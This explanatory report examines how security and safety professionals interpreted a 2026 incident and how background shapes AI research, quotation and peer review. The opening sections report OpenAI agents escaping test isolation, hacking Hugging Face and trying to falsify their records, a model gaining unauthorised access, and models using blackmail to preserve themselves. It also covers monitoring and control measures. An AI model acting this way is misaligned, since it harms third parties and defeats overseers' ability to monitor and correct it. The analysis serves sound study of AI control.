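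Jake Williams, a security specialist, called the lack of extra monitoring after the July outage "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would probably have caught the behaviour earlier. The charge is difficult to dismiss as hindsight because the company had the tool and had already seen the agents misbehave.

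The security engineer Marius Horatau went further in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), describing the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation, of a kind engineers have dealt with for more than 30 years.

### How each profession's habits contribute

Security engineers expect barriers to fail. Horatau explains that people who design web browsers assume an attacker will eventually break out of the protected area where a web page runs, so they add more layers of defence and monitoring. The intruder's motives matter little to this kind of design, because the barrier has to stop both criminals and misaligned agents. Horatau looked for the fault in the barrier, as one would expect from Qi and colleagues' distinction between safety and security.

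AI companies can look even worse when judged by the stricter standards of other industries. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which engineers often physically disconnect from the internet. She told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that nuclear engineers and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe. She also knew OpenAI from working for it as a contractor.

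Safety researchers are more used to treating a present failure as evidence about future systems. Lovely writes in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* that people in AI safety circles often talk about "warning shots". His examples include the hostile behaviour of an early Bing chatbot and experiments in which models used blackmail to preserve themselves.

Both habits can produce an explanation for almost any incident. Every breach gets past some defence, so a security specialist can always name a missing precaution afterwards, and almost any misbehaviour can seem to warn of something worse. People's usual explanations are therefore weak evidence about this incident. The warnings that OpenAI missed and the agents' attempts to falsify records are much stronger evidence, though each supports a different explanation.

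Each profession may also have blind spots. AI as Normal Technology argues that security has no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. Companies keep their losses from everyday attacks manageable, but markets are bad at pricing rare disasters. Someone trained in security might be slow to ask what a series of small escapes could lead to.

Security practitioners noticed a practical problem that a study of the agents' motives would probably have missed. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice. The staff had to switch to GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. The software developer Simon Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to protect.

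Much of this difference may come from the groups' assignments rather than their professional backgrounds. The METR and Redwood inquiry was about alignment, so its report would have focused on the agents' behaviour whoever wrote it. IANS advises companies' security teams, who can restrict an agent's access but can't retrain the model. A fairer test of the effect of background would give both groups the same documents and question, but nobody appears to have done this.

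It is also unclear how widely each profession shares the view that commentators attribute to it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that each community "largely" took one side. As evidence, their introduction links to two blog posts by safety writers and, for the security side, to the IANS article and a LinkedIn post, which are reasonable examples but not a survey.

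### An attempt to combine the two views

The two views are compatible, because an intrusion of this kind requires both an agent that tries to break out and a barrier that fails. If agents tried to break out in 100 of 10,000 test runs and the barrier stopped 99% of attempts, one agent would get out. Halving either the number of attempts or the barrier's failure rate would halve the risk.

The two groups disagree mainly about what happens as models improve. If a more capable model tries to break out in 300 runs, 30 agents get out if the barrier stops 90% of attempts, but three get out if engineers can keep it stopping 99%. This calculation is too simple because it treats the attempts as independent. In July the agents shared what they had discovered, so one success made others more likely.

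Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, tried to find a middle position in September. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the incident. But they don't think 30-year-old methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more research on control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) and think extra money would achieve more there than in alignment. They also want usable tools, organisational standards to ensure companies adopt them, and legal liability for what a company's agents do.

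This was a partial change of mind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they had argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies. They now admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking and paid too little attention to the dangers of testing models before release.

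Safety researchers could answer that control depends on seeing what agents are doing. In July the agents' attempts to edit their records mostly failed, but better agents might succeed. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents running on the same model had played a smaller part in the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. That is reassuring if progress is gradual, but Cotra thinks one more jump of this size could be enough for agents to try to establish themselves secretly inside a company.

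Security practitioners could object that if known methods would have prevented the break-in, a company that didn't use them shouldn't be able to present its failure as an unsolved research problem. Kapoor and Narayanan have largely accepted this by calling for liability. They disagree with Horatau mainly about the future. The security side's evidence is weaker there, because past success against human attackers does not show that the same defences will hold against thousands of cooperating agents.

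The compromise also adopts the security practitioners' view of where to look for the problem, but takes many of its solutions from safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan call control "security for AI agents", but Silva and Oduro classified it as safety research, and safety organisations have done much of the work on it.

### The earlier alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

Groups outside the two professions also disagreed about AI and hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to test their defences. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

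Security practitioners were often calmer. The Reuters journalist Vicens reported in May that some thought the wider response excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, considered the model a real technical advance but thought policymakers' reaction went well beyond the evidence. One researcher with early access said that for months or even years, AI had already been finding more flaws than people could deal with, and that the hard part was checking them and repairing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said criminals could already carry out ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

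These judgements drew on practical experience. Someone who has spent years working through a backlog of unrepaired flaws will be less impressed by a tool that finds more of them. Commercial interest may also explain the judgements, since Semgrep sells software that looks for flaws in code and so partly competes with Mythos. Anthropic had its own interest in a dramatic announcement. Not all the practitioners expected the calm to last. Nick Adam, of the financial company State Street, thought the high computing demands that limited who could use such a model would soon fall.

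Later events support the practitioners on timing. In late August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks could soon put hospitals and other organisations at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Four months after the Mythos announcement, the companies with the most reason to stress the danger still described much of it as yet to come.

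But the policymakers were right that the capability deserved urgent preparation. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them to break into another company, without a human directing the attack. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, cautioned that this was close to an upper limit, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that might have stopped its public products from doing the same. That is a good reason not to expect such attacks from an ordinary chatbot, but people can run openly available models without any safeguards, and OpenAI expects those models to reach similar abilities soon.

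The spring argument was also mostly about what criminals would do with Mythos, but the July attack involved no criminal. Safety researchers had worried for years about models acting on their own. Anthropic had reported a hint of this in April, when it disclosed that Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out after the model emailed one of its researchers. On this point, the safety researchers' habit of asking what a model might do unprompted proved more useful than practitioners' knowledge of existing crime.

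### Joshua Saxe and others who accept both explanations

Joshua Saxe's career seems to put him firmly on the security side. He was a contractor for the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He then spent four years at Meta, where he founded the team that tested advanced models' hacking abilities and became technical lead for AI security. He has since co-founded a security company.

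In an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe agreed with other security practitioners about the cause. He said that, given what AI could do at the time, tighter isolation and a team watching the models would have prevented the incidents. But he also said the attack had not surprised people who, like him, had been around AI safety for a long time, and he expected the problem to get harder. Companies improve agents by training thousands of copies on longer and more realistic tasks. Realistic tasks need more access to outside software, which makes the training less safe. He thought measures that would work then might no longer be enough a year later.

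Saxe blamed the poor security on working conditions. Staff at the leading companies work 60-hour weeks under constant pressure to release models before their competitors, and in his view they run dangerous tests as informally as a graduate student laboratory would. These conditions would affect security engineers and safety researchers in much the same way, so if he is right, the companies' hiring choices are less likely to explain the lapse. Saxe has run similar tests himself, and his views may also come more from that job than from his years in defence.

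His list of organisations with similar incidents supports the point. It includes Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff came from intelligence agencies. Employing people with a security background evidently doesn't guarantee that an organisation will contain the agents it tests.

Other people and organisations also cross the divide between safety researchers and security practitioners. James Mickens, a computer security professor at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*) that even leading companies cannot guarantee that their models will behave as intended. In 2025 his research group published a paper on making it harder for models to break out, and some people at the time dismissed such work as science fiction. He also said that a minority of security researchers distrust the companies' disclosures altogether,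 and that some of them suspect the companies publicise escapes to prepare for a claim that they have built human-level AI.

On the safety side, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called the attack a wake-up call about both loss of control and companies' own security. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the Cloud Security Alliance named goal-driven behaviour as perhaps the largest risk of such systems. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly considered the incident, which involved its own agents, as much a failure of alignment as of security.

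### Whether the two sides proposed different remedies

The remedies differed, though less than the explanations did. IANS recommended that organisations give agents as little access as possible, decide in advance when odd behaviour counts as an incident, and compare records across many agents. OpenAI promised stricter isolation and more monitoring, both familiar to security specialists, but also stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. METR asked for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

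| Person | Professional background | Main remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Writing about AI safety | Change how companies train models | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Ethan Perez | Safety research at an AI company | Slow development to allow time for solutions | Platformer |
| Jessica Hebenstreit | Security | A public working group on new practices and controls | IANS |
| James Mickens | Academic security research | Regulation, and checks that companies use the safety tools they have | Harvard Gazette |
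| Joshua Saxe | Defence, then AI security at Meta | Better isolation and monitoring, and an institution to track how attackers use AI | ChinaTalk |
| Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan | Computer science | Liability, research on control and organisational standards | Kapoor and Narayanan |

Safety researchers and security practitioners differ most clearly over whether to slow down AI development. A slowdown makes sense if nobody yet knows how to train a trustworthy agent, but seems excessive if the main fault was a badly isolated test. But professional background does not fully explain who supports one. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. These people build AI systems, and their companies might also benefit from rules that hold back competitors.

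There is more agreement about disclosure. Mickens argues that openness lets more people look for problems, and METR's proposal also depends on access to company records. California and New York require AI companies to report a critical incident only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI did not have to report this one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a bill in Congress would require developers to report critical incidents, submit to audits and publish safety cases. People could support the bill whichever explanation of the attack they accept.

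The two professions may not have equal influence on such laws. When Cotra, Hinton and Tegmark briefed senators on the dangers of AI in September, the security specialist Rob T. Lee complained that nobody there represented cybersecurity or incident response. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) thought the doom scenarios deserved investigation but wanted more attention to systems already in use. By October, Booth (2026) was describing the dispute as partly about who gets to decide whether AI is safe, in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*.

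## Whether background shapes the choice of problem

Researchers have much better data on medicine and on American science as a whole than on AI. Women who patent medical inventions are more likely than men to invent for women, and Black and Latino scientists write more often than others about the groups they belong to. Both patterns fit standpoint theory, which predicts that background affects the questions people ask, but neither proves that background is the cause. Surveys about AI usually find that women see somewhat more risk than men do, though some find no difference or the opposite.

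### From noticing a risk to getting money to study it

Before anyone studies a risk, they have to notice it, choose to work on it and get funding. Background could matter at any of these steps, and an effect at one step can disappear at the next. Suppose that 50% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men in a field think a problem is serious, and that a tenth of those people apply for a grant to study it. If funders accept 20% of the women's 50 applications and 25% of the men's 40, ten women and ten men end up studying the problem. A count of finished papers would then not show the gender gap that an opinion survey would.

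Surveys of AI risk measure only what people perceive. Patents and papers are better evidence about research because they show what got through all three steps, but it is harder to tell from them at which step a difference arose.

### Women inventors and women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, studied US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They found that patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents by all-male teams. For teams with a majority of women, the figure was 18%, according to AFP.

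According to Rembrand Koning's article in The Conversation, the researchers ran the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 patents through a National Library of Medicine program that labels medical texts by subject, including whether they have a female or male focus. An earlier working paper, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), gives more detail, although its figures differ somewhat from the published ones. The researchers inferred inventors' gender from their first names and, like Ding and colleagues, left out ambiguous ones.

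In the working paper, the effect was larger when women had more control over the project. The table shows how much more likely patents involving women were to have a female focus than patents by men only.

| Women's role on the patent | Increase in likelihood of a female focus |
|---|---|
| At least one woman on the team | 19.5% |
| A woman on the team, but not as lead inventor | 14% |
| A woman as lead inventor | 27% |
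| A woman working alone | Nearly 40% |

This suggests that part of the effect arises when people choose what to work on. A lead inventor can often decide what a project is about, while a junior colleague may have to accept the existing plan.

The difference is smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. About 12.8% of all the patents had a female focus, and having a woman on the team added 2.5 percentage points, so roughly 85% of the patents with a woman on the team did not have a female focus.

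### Other explanations for the patent results

At least two-thirds of the effect remained when Koning and colleagues compared patents on the same narrow disease, using categories fine enough to separate two kinds of irregular heartbeat. Women working in different branches of medicine, such as breast cancer research, might therefore explain up to a third of the effect. The rest can arise within a single disease. Diabetes, for example, is about equally common in men and women, but an inventor can choose to work on the form that occurs only in pregnancy.

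Differences between fields can also hide an effect. Women were rarer among inventors of surgical instruments than among inventors of drugs, and when the researchers pooled all the patents, those with female inventors appeared less likely to have a female focus.

| Type of patent | With a woman: female-focused | Without a woman: female-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical instruments | 20 of 100 (20%) | 144 of 900 (16%) |
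| Drugs | 90 of 900 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Both | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 152 of 1,000 (15.2%) |

Women are more likely than men to invent for women in both rows, but less likely in the total, because most of the women work on drugs, where few patents have a female focus. Comparing men and women across all of AI could mislead in the same way, since women's share varies widely between its branches.

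Growing demand for women's treatments might also have attracted women to the field. The researchers used surgical patents on each disease as a rough measure of demand, because few women had moved into surgical inventions. When they allowed for this demand, the link between women inventors and female-focused drugs hardly changed. They still acknowledged that they could not make direct causal claims, since nothing had changed the number of women inventors independently of other factors.

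Employer is harder to rule out as an explanation. *The Academic Advantage* (Sugimoto, Ni and colleagues, 2015) analysed 4.6 million US patents and found that, in every area of technology, women's patenting was proportionally more likely to take place at universities. If universities give inventors more freedom to work on neglected conditions, some of the apparent effect of gender could be due to employer. The working paper's main comparisons adjusted for the type of patent, year and team size, but not for employer.

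The working paper also credits women with nearly half of the growth in female-focused patents, which seems too high. The researchers multiplied a 25-point rise in women's involvement by 0.076. But 0.076 is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in women inventors was associated with a 0.076% increase in female-focused patents. The share of patents with a woman inventor nearly tripled, from about 12% to 35%. At that elasticity, the increase would raise the number of female-focused patents by about 9%, which would account for less than one percentage point of the roughly four-point rise in their share.

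People can learn of a problem without belonging to the group it affects. Koning, for example, told AFP that he became interested in the subject after a family member received a frightening diagnosis of postpartum preeclampsia, which causes high blood pressure after birth. He and his partner were also disappointed with the technology available to new mothers.

### Race, gender and topics in American science

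*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of research, with 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 by about 1.6 million first authors based in the United States. Its topic analysis uses about 284,000 articles in the social sciences, humanities and professional fields and 142,000 in health. A program sorted the first group into 300 topics and the second into 200 by finding words that tend to appear together.

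The researchers inferred gender from names and used census data on surnames to divide each author among racial groups, in proportion to the share of people with that surname in each group. If 70% of people with a woman's surname are Black and 30% are white, and her article is 80% about one topic, the article adds 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8) to the count of Black women on that topic and 0.24 to the count of white women. This avoids undercounting Black authors, many of whom share surnames with white authors. It probably also makes the groups' interests look more alike than they are, because the same article can count toward several groups.

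Even so, Black authors were overrepresented in research on racial discrimination, African American culture and racial disparities in health, and Latino authors in research on immigrants and political identity. Women were most common in topics such as gender-based violence, families, nursing and pregnancy. White authors were the most evenly spread across topics. Kozlowski and colleagues interpret this as greater freedom to choose topics, although they point out that a majority group would be more evenly spread anyway.

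They also estimated that if authors had matched the 2010 US population for the previous 40 years, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health. In a simple hypothetical case, if 10% of women's articles and 5% of men's are about public health, raising women's share of articles from 30% to 50% would raise public health's share of all articles from 6.5% to 7.5%, an increase of about 15%.

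This reasoning assumes that newcomers would choose the same topics as similar people already in science, and that someone would publish and pay for the extra work. But women who enter a field when it has few women may choose different topics from those who would join later, and a fixed public health budget would limit the number of extra studies. The researchers call their estimate coarse.

The study can't show why people work on these topics. A Black sociologist may study discrimination because of her own experience, because a university hired her to teach the subject, or because other departments turned her down. Kozlowski and colleagues call for causal studies that account for researchers' topics and the prestige of their institutions.

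### When funders prefer other topics

Grant applications record what people wanted to study as well as what they got money for, so they come closest to separating the choice of a problem from its funding. Kozlowski and colleagues discuss a study of medical research funding at the US National Institutes of Health, which found that Black applicants were less likely than white applicants to win grants and more likely to propose research on human subjects and health disparities. Those topics had lower success rates for applicants in general.

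Kozlowski and colleagues write that topic choice largely explained the funding gap. That may be too strong, since the title of the NIH study says only that topic choice "contributes" to it. Even a partial effect is important, because a funder could treat all applicants on a given topic equally and still give less money to one group by preferring topics that group seldom proposes.

### Who sees AI as risky

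The political scientist Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023 and published the results in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are just below the midpoint and only about half a point apart.

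The researchers attributed the gap partly to general attitudes to risk. They asked whether people would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. The two offers are worth the same on average, so someone who takes the certain money is avoiding risk. More women than men did so. Among people who preferred the gamble, men and women had similar views of AI.

That question may exaggerate how much men and women differ. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* combines data from about 7,000 participants in 54 studies that used another well-known test, and finds a negligible gender difference. It also reports that differences are more common in tests that offer a safe option, as the $1,000 question did.

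Magistro and colleagues' other explanation was that women are more exposed to harm from AI, for instance because many have clerical jobs that software could take over. This can't explain the whole gap, since women saw more risk both in jobs at risk from AI and in jobs it is likely to assist, as Fortune (2026) reports.

An experiment in the same survey tested the role of uncertainty. Respondents read about an employer that was considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that this would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the probability was 30%, women's average support for the plan was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98. When a net gain in jobs was certain, the gap disappeared. Northeastern University (2026), Magistro's employer, describes women as more sceptical than men only when the economic outcome is uncertain.

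The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty about jobs reduces women's support more than men's. But it was about a decision at work, so it doesn't show that women would worry more about AI-designed weapons or loss of control, or that a guarantee about jobs would ease those worries.

Other surveys give a mixed picture:

- *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports gender differences on five of nine measures. Women were slightly more afraid of machines rebelling, but men were slightly more worried about losing their jobs to AI.
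- *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* finds no significant gender difference in trust in AI, although women were more anxious about it.
- *Beyond Positive Response Rates* finds that Europeans' acceptance of AI at work ranged from 16% to 67% depending mainly on its use, with only modest differences between men and women.

These surveys covered workers or the general public, whose views may change once they know more about AI. The Pew Research Center's April 2025 survey is more relevant to investigators because it included both AI experts and the American public. In both groups, men were more optimistic than women about AI's effects on the country, so expertise does not seem to remove the gap. But experts' general optimism doesn't show which risks they would choose to study.

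People with the same worry can also act differently. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses a British government survey of about 9,200 people from 2023 and 2024. The gender gap in frequent personal use of generative AI was 5.3 percentage points overall, but 16.8 points among people who worried about its effects on mental health. A shared concern may likewise lead people to different research, or to none.

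### The white male effect

Risk researchers found a similar pattern with older technologies. In American surveys from the 1990s, white men rated many hazards, such as nuclear waste, as less dangerous than white women and people of colour did. This became known as the "white male effect", although a minority of white men who gave very low ratings produced much of the gap.

One explanation is social position. White men have had more control over dangerous technologies and received more of the benefits, while other people have been more exposed to the harm. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that white men who favour social hierarchy and individual freedom play down hazards when admitting the danger would threaten activities that give them status. If they are right, changing the race and gender of investigators might have little effect, because investigators'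 values would matter more.

The evidence on AI fits only part of the pattern. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them by what they expected AI to do to the economy. Women and white people were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and make products worse, while men and Black people were more likely to expect it to make workers better at their jobs. The racial difference runs in the opposite direction from the white male effect, although expecting economic damage is not quite the same as seeing danger.

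Worldview may matter for AI too, but the political pattern found in older research may be reversed. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. Borwein and colleagues found that Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 than those who expected it to help workers. Worldview doesn't fully explain the gender gap, because men in the conservatism study still saw less risk than women after the researchers controlled for political views.

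Research on another technology gives some support to social explanations. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* compares people's fears about radio waves from devices such as mobile phones. Women were more worried than men in both Germany and Greece, but the gap was almost twice as large in Greece (0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.19), which a fixed difference between the sexes would not easily explain. Greek men also trusted the authorities more than Greek women did, so trust could account for some of the gap in Greece.

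### How far the results apply to AI

Koning and colleagues expected inventors' backgrounds to matter most when an invention affects groups differently, and they chose medicine because women's and men's bodies differ. Some AI risks also affect groups differently. Sexually explicit deepfakes have disproportionately affected women (Euronews, 2026), and face-analysis software failed most often on darker-skinned women. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, so their patent study gives little reason to expect women and men to differ in how much they study that risk.

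Investigators also need enough freedom to act on what they notice. A crowdworker who is told which fault to look for in a chatbot is more like a junior member of a team of inventors than its leader. Hiring more women as testers might therefore change the research much less than putting more women in charge of it.

Even if the 35% figure applied to AI, a larger share of women would have only a modest effect on the field as a whole. If 10% of men's papers and 13.5% of women's papers were about discrimination, raising women's share of 1,000 papers from 25% to 50% would increase the number about discrimination from about 109 to 118. A rise in women's share of papers could therefore explain little of the rapid growth in AI ethics papers since 2020.

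The patent and publication studies also measured demographic background, but some of the clearest divisions among AI investigators are professional, such as the one between security engineers and safety researchers. Training may affect a person's choice of problem more than gender does, because it determines which problems they can study.

The subjects a field works on can also change faster than the people in it. In three of the five years from 2006 to 2010, the United States granted more female-focused than male-focused biomedical patents, according to Koning's article in The Conversation. In 2010, women still made up at least half of the team on only 16.2% of patents.

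## Whose AI findings are quoted, accepted and taken up

A finding about an AI risk matters only if other people hear of it, believe it and act on it. These don't always happen together. A newspaper may quote a researcher whom its readers distrust, and a company may fix a fault while disputing the audit that found it. Counts of news sources measure attention, while peer review and credibility experiments mostly measure belief. The best evidence on action is about whether later researchers use an idea, and it comes from American science in general.

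Journalists quote far more men than women about AI, but the gap is close to what one would expect if they mostly quote senior people. Evidence that people believe women less than men is weaker and partly contradictory.

### Experts in American news about AI

The largest count comes from *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a study by the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard University. It draws on more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, a survey, web browsing records and earlier research. According to Mother Jones, the news data run from July 2025 to June 2026 and include well over 100,000 experts. Men appeared as experts 4.3 times as often as women, so women made up about 19% of the total.

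The gap in headlines was much wider, with 14.6 men named for every woman. Headlines tend to name people readers already know, and men run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This gap therefore probably reflects who leads AI companies more than whose research gets covered.

The count of experts is also a count of appearances, since the American press can hardly consult 100,000 different people about AI. A few famous people can change such a count a lot. If a field has 750 men and 250 women, and journalists quote each of them ten times, the ratio of men's quotes to women's is three to one. If journalists quote five of the men another 650 times each, the ratio rises to 4.3 to one, although they still quote the other 995 people equally often.

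The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined news mentions of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small number of them received most of the attention. It also cites an earlier finding that academics make up only about 17% of the sources in AI news.

### Comparing quotations with the supply of experts

If women make up 20% of a field and journalists quote everyone in it equally often, they will quote four men for each woman. A ratio of 4.3 men to each woman is therefore evidence of bias only if women make up clearly more than a fifth of the people journalists could reasonably have quoted.

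The table gives several possible answers to who those people are. The 20% for heads of AI is a LinkedIn figure from Ημέρα's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει τις προσλήψεις* (2026), and the other shares come from workforce counts by LinkedIn, Stanford HAI and the Computing Research Association. The last column divides 4.3 by the expected ratio. A value above 1 means the average man is quoted more often than the average woman.

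| Possible pool of experts | Women in the pool | Expected men per woman | Average man's quotations relative to average woman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top executives at AI companies | 13% | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| New members of technical staff | 18% | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Heads of AI | 20% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| AI authors and inventors | 28% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| New doctors of information | 45.5% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The same news count could therefore mean that journalists favour men, favour women or treat them about equally. In practice, journalists draw on a mixture of these groups. If half of the quotations came from executives and half from authors and inventors, equal treatment would produce about 3.9 men for every woman, slightly below the observed 4.3. But if journalists mostly wanted people who study AI's effects on society, a ratio of 4.3 would be hard to explain without some preference for men.

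News coverage could still be unfair to women even if it quoted them exactly in proportion to their share of the people available to quote. If companies pass over women for senior jobs and journalists quote whoever holds those jobs, the coverage will reproduce the companies' bias even though the journalists add none of their own.

### Who gets quoted on which subject

A Spanish study compares more similar people, because it groups sources by type of work. About twenty researchers at the Carlos III University of Madrid collected data by hand on 7,115 news items about AI from 2017 to 2021 and from 2024. Europa Press' *El 41% de las noticias sobre IA en España las protagonizan hombres* reports that men made 61% of the statements from sources and women 21%, a ratio of nearly three to one. Among company presidents and senior managers, the ratio was more than four to one. Women made up 29% of sources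 from academic research.

That last figure is close to women's share of AI authors in the United States and Britain, so the Spanish press may not have neglected women academics much. The overall gap was wider partly because journalists also quoted many executives. According to the report, companies and institutions supplied a larger share of sources in 2024 and tended to displace independent women experts. Women's share of sources can evidently fall when journalists consult different professions, even if nobody prefers men.

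Women also appeared mostly in stories about research and about AI's social, ethical, educational or cultural effects, while men dominated stories about technology and business. An ethics researcher who studies discrimination may therefore get less coverage than an executive because of the subject, regardless of either person's gender. The same difficulty applies to the former employees whose warnings became famous.

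The journalist's gender seems to matter too. In Spain, women were 26% of the sources in articles by women and 19% in articles by men. ANU Reporter's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* describes the same tendency in Australian science journalism. The supply of experts alone can't explain this, because it doesn't change with the reporter. Reporters may prefer or know more people of their own gender, and editors may give women more stories about education or health, where more of the experts are women.

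### Whether AI news is unusual

Similar ratios are common outside AI news. The World Economic Forum's *Research shows four in five experts cited in online news are men* (2018) reports that British online news on all subjects cited four male experts for every female expert. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) found that journalists quoted men three times as often as women about COVID-19 and favoured experts from prestigious institutions. The AI figure is slightly higher than both, but the three studies cover different places, years and kinds of expert.

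The media may also commonly underrepresent women relative to their share of experts. According to Leidecker-Sandmann et al., research has consistently found that they cite women less than men even after allowing for women's share of scientists. *The media still quote men more often than women* (Hochstrasser, 2026) gives the example of Australian health coverage, where men were overrepresented as sources although women make up 75% of the country's health workforce.

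The example is weaker than it looks, because that workforce includes nurses and carers, while reporters mostly want to quote senior doctors and professors. The Australian figures also suggest the pattern can change fairly quickly. The figure for women quoted in science news rose from 20% in earlier studies to 45% in 2018–22, though men still appeared in 76% of articles.

### Trust in independent researchers

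Investigators gain little from being quoted if the audience doesn't believe them. Laura Manley, who directs the Shorenstein Center and co-wrote its report, told Mother Jones that independent researchers "rank among our respondents' most trusted sources on AI". This suggests that an investigator's employer affects credibility, which is encouraging for those outside the companies. But the respondents were judging a type of source, which is easier than judging a particular finding. People who say they trust independent researchers may still side with a company in a dispute over a product they like.

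Few of the survey's respondents, of either gender, said they often see women as expert voices in AI news. They may rarely see women experts because journalists seldom quote them, so the finding doesn't show that readers would believe these experts less.

IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,403 American adults in which more than half of the men said they recognised two senior figures in AI whom the researchers had made up. Men were more likely than women to do this, but the gender gap in factual knowledge of AI was much smaller than the gap in confidence. If experts behave like the public, a reporter who looks for confident sources will end up with more men. However, the survey did not test experts, and a female professor may be as confident as any man when asked about her own subject.

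### Acceptance at a machine learning conference

Reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, so their scores measure belief better than news counts do. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a main machine learning conference. For the 2,560 papers submitted in 2020, they determined the gender of first and last authors from the pronouns on personal websites or, if they found none, from names. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often the senior researcher.

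| ICLR 2020 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first authors | 10.6% | 83.8% |
| Acceptance rate, by first author | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Average reviewer score, by first author | 4.06 | 4.21 |
| Acceptance rate, by last author | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| Average reviewer score, by last author | 4.18 | 4.20 |

Based on the percentages, the conference accepted 64 of about 272 papers with women as first authors. At the men's rate it would have accepted about 74, a difference of about ten papers. If the two groups had equal chances, a gap at least this large would arise by luck about one time in five. The evidence for a gap in scores is slightly stronger, with a corresponding probability of 8.5%, but it also misses the usual 5% threshold. There was no significant difference by the gender of the last author.

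Tran and colleagues checked whether women's papers were accepted less often because they were on topics with low acceptance rates. Among papers that fitted one of their listed topics, women first authors had an acceptance rate of 22.1% and men 27.6%. If women had kept their own topics but succeeded as often as men did in each, their rate would have been 27.8%. Topic therefore doesn't explain the gap, at least when the categories are as broad as computer vision or fairness.

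They also tested for gender bias among the area chairs, the senior researchers who make the final decision after seeing the reviewers' scores. Among papers with the same average score, the author's gender made no significant difference to the decision, so any bias would have to be mainly in the scores. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, which makes direct prejudice harder, but many authors also post their papers online under their names, where reviewers may see them.

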